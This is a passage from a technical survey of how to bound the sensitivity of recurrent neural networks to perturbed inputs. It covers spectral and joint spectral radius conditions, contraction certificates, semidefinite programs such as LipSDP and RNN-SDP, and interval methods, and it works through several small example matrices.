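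Some tasks make the growth unavoidable. In a chaotic system, nearly identical starting points lead to very different futures. The Lorenz equations, a simple model of atmospheric convection, are one example. *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz, 2021) proves that if a recurrent network behaves chaotically, the Jacobian between states far apart in time grows exponentially for almost every starting point from which the network settles into that behaviour. A network that reproduces chaos therefore cannot have one finite Lipschitz constant for all sequence lengths, at least when the initial state counts as an input. In the paper's experiments, the Jacobians of a network trained on a simple cycle decayed with time, while those of a network trained on the Lorenz system grew rapidly.

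### The link with exploding and vanishing gradients

The same products cause a well-known difficulty in training. To adjust W_h, gradient descent needs the derivative of the loss, which measures the network's error, with respect to W_h. Since W_h acts at every step, this derivative is a sum over steps. The term for step k multiplies the immediate effect of W_h on h_k by the effect of h_k on h_T, and then by the effect of h_T on the loss. The middle factor is

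∂h_T/∂h_k = D_T W_h D_{T−1} W_h … D_{k+1} W_h

If this product shrinks towards zero, early steps contribute almost nothing to the gradient and the network cannot learn from distant events, which is called the vanishing gradient problem. If the product grows exponentially, the gradient explodes and a single update can move the weights far from good values.

Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, note that the middle factor also appears in the derivative with respect to the inputs. Raising it lets the network learn from distant events, but also makes it more sensitive to every input in between, including irrelevant ones. For tanh networks, they show that gradients must vanish if W_h is small enough and can explode only if it is larger. They state the threshold in terms of the largest eigenvalue, but their proof for nonlinear networks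 needs the spectral norm to be below 1. A norm above 1 allows gradients to explode but doesn't guarantee it. *On Orthogonal Recurrent Neural Networks Quantization* (2024) notes that whether they explode also depends on the activation slopes at each time step.

Training and robustness differ in which slopes matter. A training gradient depends on the trajectories that the training data produce, while a global Lipschitz constant depends on the worst trajectory that any input can produce. A single tanh neuron shows how far apart these can be:

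h_t = tanh(2h_{t−1} + x_t)

With zero input, this neuron has two stable resting states, at about 0.96 and −0.96. Near either of them, tanh is so flat that each step multiplies a small perturbation by about 0.17. On any sequence that keeps the neuron near a resting state, the gradient vanishes within a few steps and the network looks very robust. But near h = 0, where the slope of tanh is close to 1, each step roughly doubles a small perturbation. If two runs start at h = 0 with first inputs of 0.000001 and −0.000001, and zero inputs afterwards, they settle at about 0.96 and −0.96 by step 30. The difference between their outputs is then almost a million times the difference between their first inputs. Pascanu and colleagues use a similar one-neuron network to show that gradients explode where a small change determines which resting state the network reaches.

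The Lyapunov exponent is the standard measure of the average growth of perturbations along one trajectory. The largest exponent is the logarithm of the Jacobian product's spectral norm, divided by the number of steps, as the number of steps goes to infinity. In the one-neuron example it is about −1.8 at a resting state and 0.69 on the trajectory that stays at zero. Engelken (2023), in *Gradient Flossing*, penalises the squares of the largest exponents during training. This pushes the exponents towards zero so that gradients neither explode nor vanish. Networks of 32 tanh neurons reached their target exponents in fewer than 100 rounds of training. An exponent of zero is good for learning long dependencies, but perturbations then persist on average, much as they do at ‖W_h‖ = 1. The exponent also describes only the trajectories on which Engelken computes it.

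Miller and Hardt found the same gap between typical and worst-case behaviour in trained networks. Many networks that were unstable by their definition, which covers all states and inputs, behaved stably on the data. This explains how training can succeed when the norm bound is extremely large, but it does not protect against an attacker, who can choose inputs unlike the data.

Gradient clipping, the most common remedy for exploding gradients, does not make a network more robust to perturbed inputs either. Pascanu and colleagues introduced a form that shortens any gradient longer than a set threshold before it changes the weights, which limits only the size of a training step. Adding noise to the hidden states during training does affect how the network responds to its inputs. Lim, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Recurrent Neural Networks*, show that small noise has, on average,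 nearly the same effect as adding a penalty containing the Jacobian products to the loss. Their networks withstood perturbed inputs better than other recurrent models did. But the penalty depends on the products along the training sequences, so it can leave a rare trajectory, like the one through zero in the one-neuron example, as sensitive as before.

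## Which condition on the recurrent matrix keeps the bound finite at every length?

If the spectral norm of the recurrent matrix W_h is below 1, one finite bound covers sequences of every length, but many networks in which every perturbation dies out fail this condition. A spectral radius below 1 is a weaker condition, but it does not guarantee such a bound. The network applies new activation slopes after each multiplication by W_h, so the bound depends on products that are not simply powers of W_h. Two small matrices illustrate the problem with each condition.

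### Two test matrices

Let A be the matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5). Its spectral norm is about 2.12, so the norm bound allows a perturbation to grow about 1,800-fold in ten steps, but the perturbation actually fades. A slope matrix D is diagonal with entries between 0 and 1, so the entries of DA are never larger than those of A. A product of k such factors therefore has entries no larger than those of A^k, which has 0.5^k on the diagonal and 2k × 0.5^(k−1) in the upper right corner. The corner entry is 2 after one step and after two, 0.63 after five and 0.04 after ten. A norm below 1 is sufficient for a finite bound, but this example shows that it is not necessary.

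Let the recurrent matrix B have rows (1.2, −1) and (1, −0.4). Its eigenvalues are 0.4 ± 0.6i, so its spectral radius is about 0.72 and its powers converge to zero. With ReLU, a perturbation can still grow, because ReLU can switch neuron 2 off. Neuron 2 normally reduces neuron 1's state through the entry −1. When neuron 2 is off, neuron 1's state is multiplied by 1.2 at every step.

Small, constant inputs can keep neuron 2 off. Suppose W_x is the identity matrix, the bias is zero and the network starts from zero. A first input of (1, −2) produces the state (1, 0). If every later input is (−0.2, −2), neuron 1 computes 1.2 − 0.2 = 1 and neuron 2 receives 1 − 2 = −1, so the state stays at (1, 0). Raising the first entry of x_1 by one billionth then changes the state by an amount that grows by a factor of 1.2 per step. At step 100, the state has changed by about 0.07, or 69 million times the change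 in the input. The Lipschitz constant of this network is at least 1.2^(T−1), so a spectral radius below 1 is not sufficient. Using tanh instead of ReLU hardly helps, because inputs can hold neuron 1 where tanh is steepest while they push neuron 2 to where tanh is almost flat.

If the inputs can hold every neuron at slope 1, the products of the step Jacobians are powers of W_h, so a spectral radius of W_h above 1 rules out a finite bound across all lengths.

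### Nonnegative weights

B fails because switching off neuron 2 removes a negative contribution. This cannot happen if W_h has no negative entries, and a spectral radius below 1 is then enough to keep the bound finite at every length.

The proof compares matrices entry by entry. Every entry of D W_h lies between 0 and the corresponding entry of W_h. Multiplying k such factors gives

0 ≤ D_k W_h … D_2 W_h D_1 W_h ≤ W_h^k

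in every entry. Raising the entries of a nonnegative matrix never lowers its spectral norm, so the norm of the product is at most ‖W_h^k‖. If the spectral radius is below 1, these norms eventually shrink exponentially, and the sum 1 + ‖W_h‖ + ‖W_h²‖ + … is finite. If no input changes by more than ε, the state changes by at most ε‖W_x‖ times this sum, for every T. For A the sum is about 9.2.

*Delay-Independent Stability of Nonlinear Delay Differential Equations via Isospectral Reduction* (2025) relies on a similar monotonicity for systems with time delays, together with a theorem by Blondel and Nesterov on sets of nonnegative matrices.

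The argument also covers negative weights if each entry is replaced by its absolute value. The resulting matrix must then have a spectral radius below 1. This test ignores cancellation between positive and negative weights, so it can reject harmless networks. It correctly rejects B, whose matrix of absolute values has a spectral radius of 1.88.

### The joint spectral radius

The joint spectral radius measures how fast products can grow when someone chooses each factor freely from a set of matrices. For a recurrent network, the set contains D W_h for every slope matrix D, and the joint spectral radius is

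lim (k → ∞) max ‖D_k W_h … D_1 W_h‖^(1/k)

where the maximum covers all choices of D_1 to D_k. The limit is the same for every norm. The maximum always occurs with slopes of exactly 0 or 1, because the norm of the product is a convex function of each single slope. A network with n neurons therefore needs only the 2^n matrices in which each neuron is either on or off.

If the joint spectral radius is below 1, all products shrink exponentially as they get longer, so one finite Lipschitz bound covers every length. The joint spectral radius is 0.5 for A, which meets this condition. For B it is at least 1.2, because the factor with neuron 2 off can repeat forever.

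The converse does not hold, because the network may be unable to produce the worst sequence of slopes. The joint spectral radius depends only on W_h, whereas the slopes also depend on W_x, the bias and the initial state. The ReLU network with matrix B is a counterexample if it has no bias, a zero initial state and an input that reaches only neuron 2. Neuron 1 receives 1.2 times its own state minus the state of neuron 2. It starts at zero and neuron 2 is never negative, so neuron 1 stays at zero. Neuron 2 then computes ReLU(−0.4h + x), where h is its own previous state, so each step multiplies an existing difference in its state by at most 0.4. If no input changes by more than ε, the state changes by at most ε/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.67ε, at every length, even though the joint spectral radius is at least 1.2.

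The joint spectral radius is the exact worst-case rate when W_x has full row rank, because a suitable x_t can then set every neuron's total input to any value, whatever the previous state. With ReLU, the inputs can therefore produce every sequence of on-off patterns, and with tanh they can come arbitrarily close to each one. Full row rank requires at least as many input entries as neurons. A network that reads one sensor value into 64 neurons fails this condition, so its joint spectral radius may overstate the worst-case rate.

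Blondel and Tsitsiklis (2000), in *The boundedness of all products of a pair of matrices is undecidable*, describe a way to approximate the joint spectral radius of any finite set of matrices. Among all products of k factors, the k-th root of the largest norm is an upper bound, and the k-th root of the largest spectral radius is a lower bound. The best upper and lower bounds approach each other as k grows. For A, every product of five factors has norm at most 0.63, so the joint spectral radius is below 1. For B, a single factor has spectral radius 1.2, so the joint spectral radius is above 1. Checking every product is infeasible for larger networks, because 64 neurons have 2^64 on-off patterns at a single step. Blondel and Tsitsiklis also recall that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the joint spectral radius in general unless P = NP.

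### What is undecidable

A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly for every instance. Two undecidability theorems cover closely related problems, but neither settles whether the bound is finite.

Blondel, Bournez and colleagues, in *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable*, study the system x_{t+1} = σ(M x_t), where the matrix M has rational entries and σ clips each number to the range from −1 to 1. This is a plain recurrent network without inputs or biases. They prove that no algorithm can decide, for every M, whether the state converges to zero from every starting point. The same holds for three related properties:

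- global asymptotic stability, which also requires that states starting near zero stay near it
- whether every trajectory reaches zero exactly
- whether all trajectories do so within a common number of steps

In their proof, Blondel and colleagues build systems that simulate Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by encoding the tape's contents in two numbers. Hooper proved that no algorithm can decide whether a machine halts from every possible configuration, and Blondel and colleagues turn that problem into one about convergence to zero.

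The problem stays undecidable even if M is nilpotent, which means that some power of M is zero and therefore all its eigenvalues are too. It is decidable if M is symmetric. For general M, an algorithm can confirm global asymptotic stability whenever it holds. It first checks that the eigenvalues of M lie below 1 in absolute value. Then it computes the image of the cube [−1, 1]^n after each step until the image lies strictly inside the cube, where σ no longer clips anything. If the system is unstable, this search may never end.

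Blondel and Tsitsiklis prove that no algorithm can decide whether the joint spectral radius of a finite set of rational matrices is at most 1, even for sets of two matrices. They start from the undecidable problem of whether a probabilistic automaton, a machine that changes state at random as it reads a word, accepts any word with probability above a given threshold λ. They add a matrix that restarts the machine after acceptance and multiplies by 1/λ. If some word is accepted with probability above λ, repeating it produces exponential growth. Otherwise, the joint spectral radius is at most 1. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) extends the result to pairs of matrices with only positive entries.

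The theorem concerns whether the joint spectral radius is at most 1, but a finite bound needs it to be below 1. Blondel and Tsitsiklis left the decidability of "below 1" open, and *A note on the Joint Spectral Radius* (2015) still described it as unknown. Debauche, Edwards and colleagues, in *Stability Analysis of Switched Linear Systems with Neural Lyapunov Functions*, state that "smaller than one" is undecidable, which goes beyond what Blondel and Tsitsiklis proved. The difficult cases are those where the radius is exactly 1, because the upper estimates eventually fall below 1 if the radius does, and the lower estimates eventually exceed 1 if the radius does. According to *Characterizations of contracting Hurwitz bisets* (2025), "below 1" becomes decidable when it is known that repeating some finite product achieves the fastest growth. An engineer can avoid the problem by rejecting any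 network whose estimates stay close to 1.

A recurrent network can converge to zero without inputs and still have a Lipschitz constant that grows without bound as sequences get longer. The ReLU network with matrix B is an example. Without inputs or biases, it reaches zero within five steps from every starting state. From (1, 0), for example, it passes through (1.2, 1), (0.44, 0.8) and (0, 0.12) before reaching (0, 0). With inputs, its Lipschitz constant grows at least as fast as 1.2^(T−1). Deidda, Guglielmi and Tudisco (2025), in *Nonlinear Joint Spectral Radius*, note that convergence and sensitivity to small changes are closely linked in linear systems but usually not in nonlinear ones. They establish a link for networks whose weights and biases are all nonnegative, with activations such as ReLU or the sigmoid. For these networks, they define a nonlinear joint spectral radius that determines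 stability and limits how far trajectories can separate.

The theorem about the joint spectral radius also does not settle the Lipschitz question. It covers arbitrary sets of matrices, whereas a network's matrices all have the form D W_h. When W_h is nonnegative, this form reduces the question to an ordinary spectral radius, even though the problem is undecidable for general sets of nonnegative matrices. A network can also have a finite bound when its joint spectral radius is above 1, if no input produces the activation patterns that make the matrix products grow.

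### Contraction in a weighted norm

A network is contracting if any two runs with the same inputs but different states approach each other by at least a fixed factor r < 1 per step, in some norm. The Euclidean norm is only one choice. A common alternative is the weighted norm

‖v‖_P = √(vᵀ P v)

where P is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. If P is diagonal, the norm amounts to measuring each neuron on its own scale.

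Multiplying neuron 2's coordinate by 4 and leaving neuron 1's unchanged, which corresponds to P = diag(1, 16), is enough to make A contracting. In the new coordinates, A has rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0.5), and its spectral norm is about 0.81. The activation acts on each neuron separately, so it still cannot enlarge a difference after rescaling. Each step therefore shrinks the rescaled difference to at most 0.81 of its size.

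The rescaling lengthens a vector by a factor between 1 and 4, so in the original coordinates the difference after k steps is at most 4 × 0.81^k times its initial size. The constant in front must exceed 1 because A can double a perturbation before shrinking it. If no input changes by more than ε, the state changes by at most 4‖W_x‖ε/(1 − 0.81), or about 21‖W_x‖ε. This bound holds at every length but is more than twice the 9.2‖W_x‖ε obtained by adding up the norms of the powers of A. A stronger rescaling does not necessarily tighten the bound. Multiplying neuron 2 by 20 lowers the per-step factor from 0.81 to 0.55 but raises the bound to about 45‖W_x‖ε.

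For a general P, the constant is m, the square root of the ratio of P's largest eigenvalue to its smallest. The bound for persistent changes is m‖W_x‖ε/(1 − r), so a useful certificate needs both a small r and a P whose eigenvalues are not too far apart.

Debauche and colleagues cite a 1960 theorem by Rota and Strang that the joint spectral radius is the smallest growth factor that a single norm can achieve or approach for all matrices in the set. A joint spectral radius below 1 therefore guarantees that the network is contracting in some norm, but this may not be a norm of the form ‖v‖_P. Restricting the search to such norms can multiply the best factor by up to √n in n dimensions, or 8 with 64 neurons, so failing to find a suitable P does not prove that perturbations grow.

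### From activation slopes to a matrix inequality

Checking a candidate P against all 2^n on-off patterns is impossible for large networks. A quadratic inequality for the activations replaces these checks with one.

Compare two runs. Let u be the difference in one neuron's total input and v the difference in its output. If the activation has slopes in [0, 1], v lies between 0 and u, so

v(u − v) ≥ 0

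For slopes in [−1, 1], the corresponding inequality is u² − v² ≥ 0. Now let d be the difference between the previous states of the two runs, which receive the same input x_t. The total inputs then differ by W_h d. Multiply each neuron's inequality by a positive weight and add the results. With the weights on the diagonal of a matrix Q, and v now standing for the vector of all output differences, slopes in [0, 1] give

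vᵀ Q (W_h d − v) ≥ 0

Contraction requires vᵀPv ≤ r² dᵀPd for every d and v that the network can produce. This follows if

vᵀPv − r² dᵀPd + 2vᵀQ(W_h d − v) ≤ 0

for all vectors d and v, including ones that the network cannot produce. For differences that do occur in the network, the last term is at least zero, so the first two terms together must be at most zero.

The left side is a quadratic form in d and v. It is at most zero for all d and v exactly when the block matrix with rows (−r²P, W_hᵀQ) and (QW_h, P − 2Q) has no positive eigenvalue. For fixed W_h and r, this condition is a linear matrix inequality in P and Q, which a convex solver can test in polynomial time. For a network with 64 neurons, the inequality has 2,144 unknowns. Its size does not depend on T, unlike the size of the semidefinite programs that bound the unrolled network.

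*Contracting Neural Networks* (Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues, 2026) derives this inequality and seven others, covering slopes in [−1, 1] and in [0, 1], discrete and continuous time, and two architectures. The firing-rate network matches a plain recurrent network, while the Hopfield network applies the activation before the matrix instead of after it. A matrix satisfies the condition for one architecture exactly when its transpose satisfies the corresponding condition for the other.

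For slopes in [−1, 1], the terms that mix d and v disappear, which simplifies the condition. Gokhale and colleagues prove that it then holds for some r < 1 exactly when W_h is Schur diagonally stable, meaning that W_hᵀQW_h − Q has only negative eigenvalues for some diagonal matrix Q with positive entries. Equivalently, some rescaling of the individual neurons brings the spectral norm of W_h below 1, as it did for A.

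More matrices satisfy the condition for slopes in [0, 1]. One example is the matrix C with rows (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, −0.4). No rescaling of its neurons brings the spectral norm below 1.23, because C with its second row reversed in sign has an eigenvalue of 1.23, which rescaling cannot change. An activation with slopes in [−1, 1] could cause this reversal, but ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid never reverse a sign. For slopes in [0, 1], C satisfies the inequality with Q equal to the identity, r = 0.89 and a matrix P with rows (1.19, −0.48) and (−0.48, 1.19). The off-diagonal entries of P matter because they make the norm depend on how the two neurons differ together. The constant m for this P is about 1.53, and the bound for persistent changes is about 14‖W_x‖ε.

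B satisfies neither inequality. Each would imply contraction for every on-off pattern, including the one in which neuron 1 grows by 1.2 per step.

### In what sense the conditions are sharp

Gokhale and colleagues describe their conditions as sharp. In an extended version, *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory*, Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026) explain that the S-lemma, which they use in the derivation, can give no tighter conditions from these slope inequalities. The S-lemma step proves one inequality by adding a nonnegative quadratic term to another. The conditions are proven sufficient for contraction, but there is no matching proof that they are necessary in the general case, so failing the test does not establish that a network's perturbations grow.

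The conditions are optimal for symmetric matrices in continuous time. A continuous-time network follows

dh/dt = −h + φ(W_h h + W_x x + b)

and contraction there means that two runs approach each other exponentially at some rate c. If W_h is symmetric and its largest eigenvalue α lies between 0 and 1, the condition for slopes in [0, 1] certifies the rate 1 − α. No certificate can give a faster rate, because the network with all slopes equal to 1 approaches at exactly this rate. In discrete time, the simple norm test is already exact for symmetric matrices when the inputs can hold all slopes at 1.

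Results in continuous time do not carry over to networks that update in steps. Gokhale and colleagues prove that any matrix that passes a discrete-time test with factor r also passes the continuous-time test with rate (1 − r²)/2, but the converse is false. For example, a single neuron with weight −2 contracts at rate 1 in continuous time, because the negative weight only speeds up the decay. In discrete time, the update φ(−2h + x) can double a perturbation and reverse its sign at every step.

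ReLU satisfies stronger constraints than its slope range implies, so tighter conditions might exist for it. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (2024) derives all quadratic constraints that a layer of ReLUs satisfies, and *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) uses such constraints to prove stability and bound the ordinary gain. These constraints do not automatically improve a contraction test, because a constraint on a single run need not apply to the difference between two runs. For example, a ReLU with input s and output z always satisfies z(s − z) = 0, because z is either 0 or s. If two runs have inputs 1 and −1, their outputs are 1 and 0. The input difference is 2 and the output difference is 1, so the same expression gives 1 × (2 − 1) = 1 instead of 0.

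### The 1-norm and the maximum norm

Contraction can also be measured in the 1-norm, which sums the absolute values of a vector's entries, or the maximum norm, which takes the largest absolute value. Both norms allow a separate positive weight for each neuron.

In discrete time, a matrix's factor in the weighted maximum norm is its largest weighted row sum of absolute values. Activation slopes between −1 and 1 cannot increase these row sums. Adjusting the norm's weights can make the factor reach or approach the spectral radius of the matrix of absolute values, but not go below it. The same is true for the weighted 1-norm, so both norms give the absolute-value test that extended the result for nonnegative weights. A related condition appears in the analysis of interval boxes.

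The absolute-value test takes less computation than a linear matrix inequality because it needs only one eigenvalue, but it is stricter. Every matrix that passes it is Schur diagonally stable, but some Schur diagonally stable matrices fail it. One example is the matrix E with rows (0.6, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.6). E rotates vectors and shrinks them to 0.85 of their length, so it passes the ordinary norm test. It fails the absolute-value test because taking absolute values removes the minus sign and the cancellation it produces, which gives a spectral radius of 1.2.

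| Matrix | Spectral norm | Spectral radius | Spectral radius of absolute values | LMI for slopes in [−1, 1] | LMI for slopes in [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (0.5, 2), (0, 0.5) | 2.12 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Passes | Passes |
| B: (1.2, −1), (1, −0.4) | 1.88 | 0.72 | 1.88 | Fails | Fails |
| C: (0.8, −0.6), (0.6, −0.4) | 1.23 | 0.20 | 1.23 | Fails | Passes |
| E: (0.6, 0.6), (−0.6, 0.6) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.20 | Passes | Passes |

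(All tests are for discrete time.)

*Non-Euclidean Contraction Analysis of Continuous-Time Neural Networks* (Davydov, Proskurnikov and Bullo, 2021) develops the theory for these two norms in continuous time. It uses the logarithmic norm, which measures how fast a matrix can make a vector grow over a very short time. For the maximum norm, the logarithmic norm is the largest row sum when each diagonal entry keeps its sign and the other entries are replaced by their absolute values. A negative diagonal entry therefore lowers its row sum, whereas in discrete time its absolute value raises the sum, so the neuron with weight −2 passes in continuous time.

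Davydov and colleagues show that, for firing-rate networks in the maximum norm, the worst case over all 2^n combinations of extreme slopes reduces to two matrices, one with every slope at its minimum and one with every slope at its maximum. A bisection search then finds the best weights by solving a linear program at each step. In some special cases, it is enough to replace the off-diagonal entries with their absolute values and check that all eigenvalues of the resulting matrix have negative real parts.

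Davydov, Proskurnikov and Bullo (2022) point out in the conference version, *Non-Euclidean Contractivity of Recurrent Neural Networks*, that linear programs are easier to solve than linear matrix inequalities of similar size, but can give weaker results. Their example is the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1), which is E before scaling by 0.6. As a continuous-time linear system, it makes vectors grow at rate 1, and its Euclidean logarithmic norm is also 1. In the 1-norm or the maximum norm, the smallest logarithmic norm that any weights can give is 2.

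## Can the tight methods for feedforward networks be run on the unrolled network?

A contraction test shows that one finite bound holds for every sequence length, but that bound can be well above the true constant. Some applications only need a bound for a fixed number of steps, such as a controller's planning horizon. For these, the accurate semidefinite methods for feedforward networks should apply to the unrolled network. The best known of these methods is LipSDP, and its recurrent version is RNN-SDP.

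### How LipSDP works

Fazlyab and colleagues built LipSDP on the slope inequality from the previous section, v(u − v) ≥ 0, where u is the difference between a neuron's total inputs in two runs and v is the difference between its outputs.

Take a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W_1 φ(W_0 x + b_0) + b_1. Let d be the difference between two inputs and v the resulting difference between the hidden layer's outputs. The biases cancel, so the output changes by W_1 v. A number L is a valid bound if ‖W_1 v‖² ≤ L²‖d‖² for every d and v that the network can produce. Checking this directly is intractable for large networks, so LipSDP uses a stricter condition. It requires a diagonal matrix Q of nonnegative multipliers, one per neuron, such that

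‖W_1 v‖² − L²‖d‖² + 2vᵀQ(W_0 d − v) ≤ 0

for all vectors d and v, whether or not the network can produce them. As in the contraction test, the last term is at least zero for real differences, so L is then valid. The left side depends linearly on L² and Q, so a convex solver can find the smallest L² that any Q allows.

The function f(x) = φ(3x) − φ(2x) from the first section is small enough to work through by hand. Its product bound is √13 × √2, or about 5.1. With multipliers 1 and 1.5 and L = 3, the left side of the inequality equals −(v_1 + v_2 − 3d)² − v_2². This is never positive, so 3 is a valid bound. With ReLU the true constant of this function is 1, but LipSDP cannot get below 3 because it ignores biases, and the function φ(3x) − φ(2x − 100), which has the same weights, reaches a slope of 3.

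In deeper networks every hidden neuron has its own multiplier, and the matrix grows with the total number of neurons. For networks with one hidden layer, Fazlyab and colleagues' computation took 5 seconds with 500 neurons and 735 seconds with 3,000. For deep networks they split the layers into groups, bounded each group separately and multiplied the results. This method took about 12 minutes for 500 layers of 100 neurons, or 4 minutes with a single multiplier per layer. The resulting bound has some of the looseness of the product bound, because it doesn't account for how neighbouring groups align.

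The original paper also described a more accurate version with extra multipliers for pairs of neurons, but that version is wrong. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) gives a counterexample in which two tanh neurons together approximate a cosine. The slope of this network exceeds 0.9, yet the paired version accepts any L above zero as a bound. The extra inequalities imply that if one neuron's total input rises by more than another's, its output rises by at least as much as the other's. This can fail when the two neurons start at different points on the activation curve. With ReLU, raising one neuron's input from −1.5 to 0 leaves its output at zero, while raising another's from 0 to 1 raises its output by 1. Later methods, such as the one in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025), therefore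 use only one multiplier per neuron, as does RNN-SDP.

### From LipSDP to RNN-SDP

An unrolled network differs from the networks LipSDP was made for in that an input enters at every layer and the initial state can vary. Hamelbeck and Schiffer deal with both by stacking everything into one vector:

z = (x_1, …, x_N, h_0, h_1, …, h_N)

With m inputs per step, n neurons and N steps, z has mN + n(N + 1) entries. Write Δ for the difference between two runs. RNN-SDP measures only the last output and counts h_0 as an input, so L is valid if

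‖W_y Δh_N‖² − L²(‖Δh_0‖² + ‖Δx_1‖² + … + ‖Δx_N‖²) ≤ 0

for every pair of runs. The left side is a single quadratic form in Δz. It cannot be at most zero for all vectors Δz (unless W_y is zero), because nothing in it ties Δh_N to the inputs. The slope inequalities provide that tie. Each step t contributes the term

2Δh_tᵀ Q_t (W_h Δh_{t−1} + W_x Δx_t − Δh_t)

which is at least zero for any two real runs. Q_t is again a diagonal matrix of nonnegative multipliers, and it may differ from step to step although the weights do not. If the quadratic form plus all N of these terms is at most zero for every vector Δz, then L is a valid bound. The solver minimises L² over the nN multipliers.

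The program accounts for how successive steps align, which the norm bound ignores. For example, suppose W_x and W_y are identity matrices and the recurrent matrix has rows (0, 2) and (0, 0), so its square is zero. At N = 100, the norm bound for RNN-SDP's budget is about 10³⁰. Setting the multipliers by hand shows that RNN-SDP gives √5, or about 2.24, at every length, which is the true constant with tanh. When the true constant grows with length, the program's bound must grow too. For the ReLU network with matrix B from the previous section, any valid bound at N = 100 must exceed 69 million.

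The program gets large quickly. With 64 neurons and three inputs per step, the matrix has 734 rows for 10 steps, 6,764 for 100 and 67,064 for 1,000. Storing every entry of the 1,000-step matrix in double precision would take about 36 gigabytes, although most of the entries are zero.

Each program also bounds only one output, so a bound on the output after 100 steps does not apply to the output after 50. Hamelbeck and Schiffer therefore solve a separate program for each length from 1 to N and take the largest result. A single program for all the outputs would give a looser bound on each one, as in the scalar recurrence.

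### The three-tank experiment

Hamelbeck and Schiffer tested RNN-SDP on 100 tanh networks that predict the water levels in three connected tanks from the inflows. The data were 1,000 simulated sequences of 100 steps each. A penalty pushed ‖W_h‖ down during training, which did not stop until this norm was below 1.

The bound was compared with the results of two searches for pairs of inputs whose outputs differ greatly relative to the distance between the inputs. Any such pair gives a lower limit on the true constant. The random search tried ten million pairs. The active search used gradient ascent on both the input and its perturbation, from five starting points.

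At length 1, the bound was on average less than 1% above the result of the active search. The gap widened with length and settled at about 30%. The true constant lies between the two values, so the bound is on average at most about 30% too high. Hamelbeck and Schiffer attribute the gap to the relaxation rather than to the search, but their results cannot separate the two causes, and gradient ascent over 300 inputs may well miss the worst pair. The random search found smaller constants than the active search, increasingly so on longer sequences, so relying on it would make the networks seem more robust than they are.

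A bound that is 30% too high reduces a certified radius by less than a quarter. That loss is small compared with the factor of more than a thousand that Scaman and Virmaux measured for the product bound on ten-layer networks, though the networks are very different. The simple norm bound takes almost no time to compute and, because ‖W_h‖ is below 1 here, is already finite at every length. Hamelbeck and Schiffer did not include it in the comparison, so it is unclear how much accuracy the semidefinite program adds. They also don't report the number of neurons or the solver's running time. RNN-SDP does not need ‖W_h‖ below 1, since the constant for a fixed length is always finite, but its accuracy is untested on the unstable networks that ordinary training tends to produce.

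Knowing that every input lies between −1 and 1 lowered the bound by only 1.1% on average. Interval arithmetic uses this range to limit each neuron's total input at each step, which limits its slope. But tanh is steepest at zero, so a neuron whose total input can be zero keeps an upper slope limit of 1, and only its lower limit improves. For total inputs between −2 and 2, for example, the slopes lie between 0.07 and 1 instead of between 0 and 1. Kuang and colleagues point out more generally that propagating bounds through a network gives little information when the input region is large. They also note that for sufficiently small regions, the local constant can be computed to any accuracy in polynomial time.

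### Why the constant fell with length

In the tank experiment, the constant fell over roughly the first ten steps and then levelled off, even though longer sequences have more inputs that can change. It fell because a single limit on the perturbation's size covers both errors in the initial state h_0 and changes to the inputs. At length 1, an error in h_0 passes through W_h once before it reaches the output. At length 50, it passes through 50 times and almost vanishes, so the worst perturbation changes only the inputs.

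A stable recurrence does not always behave this way. For h_t = a h_{t−1} + b x_t with output h_N, the squared constant is

L² = a^(2N) + b²(1 − a^(2N)) / (1 − a²)

The first term comes from the initial state and the second from the inputs. The constant falls with N if b² is smaller than 1 − a², and rises if b² is larger. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, it falls from 0.92 at one step to 0.55 at ten and 0.46 at a hundred. With b = 1, it rises from 1.35 to 2.29. The falling curves therefore suggest that a unit error in the state had a larger effect on these networks than any input changes of the same total size. The training loss may have contributed to this, since it left out the first 25 outputs of each sequence, which an initial error affects most.

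Short lengths matter most for a model that restarts often from an estimated state, and RNN-SDP is most accurate at those lengths. In this experiment, the bound for step 1 is on average the largest, so it also serves as the single bound for all outputs up to step 100. An analysis with h_0 fixed would have missed these largest values.

### Validated interval computation

In *Validated Computation of Lipschitz Constant of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Guo, Li and Farjudian (2023) had earlier bounded the constant of plain recurrent networks without a semidefinite program. Their method uses intervals to enclose the Clarke gradient, which extends the derivative to functions with kinks. Luo and colleagues define this gradient as the convex hull of the limits of nearby gradients, so for ReLU at zero it contains every number from 0 to 1.

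When the inputs lie in a given box, interval arithmetic gives lower and upper limits for every entry of the Jacobian, and these give an upper bound on its norm. The bound is loose for a large box and tightens as the box shrinks, so Guo and colleagues search by bisection, which narrows the estimate and locates the part of the input domain where the network is least robust.

The method grew out of work on feedforward networks in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues, 2022). The 2023 journal version includes a proof that the feedforward algorithm is complete for differentiable networks, and its software accounts for floating-point rounding errors. Semidefinite solvers normally stop at a tolerance and may return a matrix with a slightly positive eigenvalue, so a strict certificate from RNN-SDP needs a separate check.

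Unlike RNN-SDP, an interval method takes into account the biases and the slopes that inputs in the box can actually produce. However, the number of possible boxes doubles with each added dimension of the input domain. Three inputs over ten steps make a 30-dimensional domain, and halving it once in each dimension produces about a billion boxes, though bisection need not visit them all. Hamelbeck and Schiffer therefore consider the method most valuable for short sequences with few inputs. It also assumes a fixed initial state.

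### Bounding one layer at a time

The matrix in LipSDP is mostly zeros, because each slope inequality links only neighbouring layers. Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, use this to split the large condition exactly into a series of small ones. They work forward through the network, and at layer i they compute a matrix M_i from the one before:

M_i = 2Q_i − Q_i W_i M_{i−1}⁻¹ W_iᵀ Q_i

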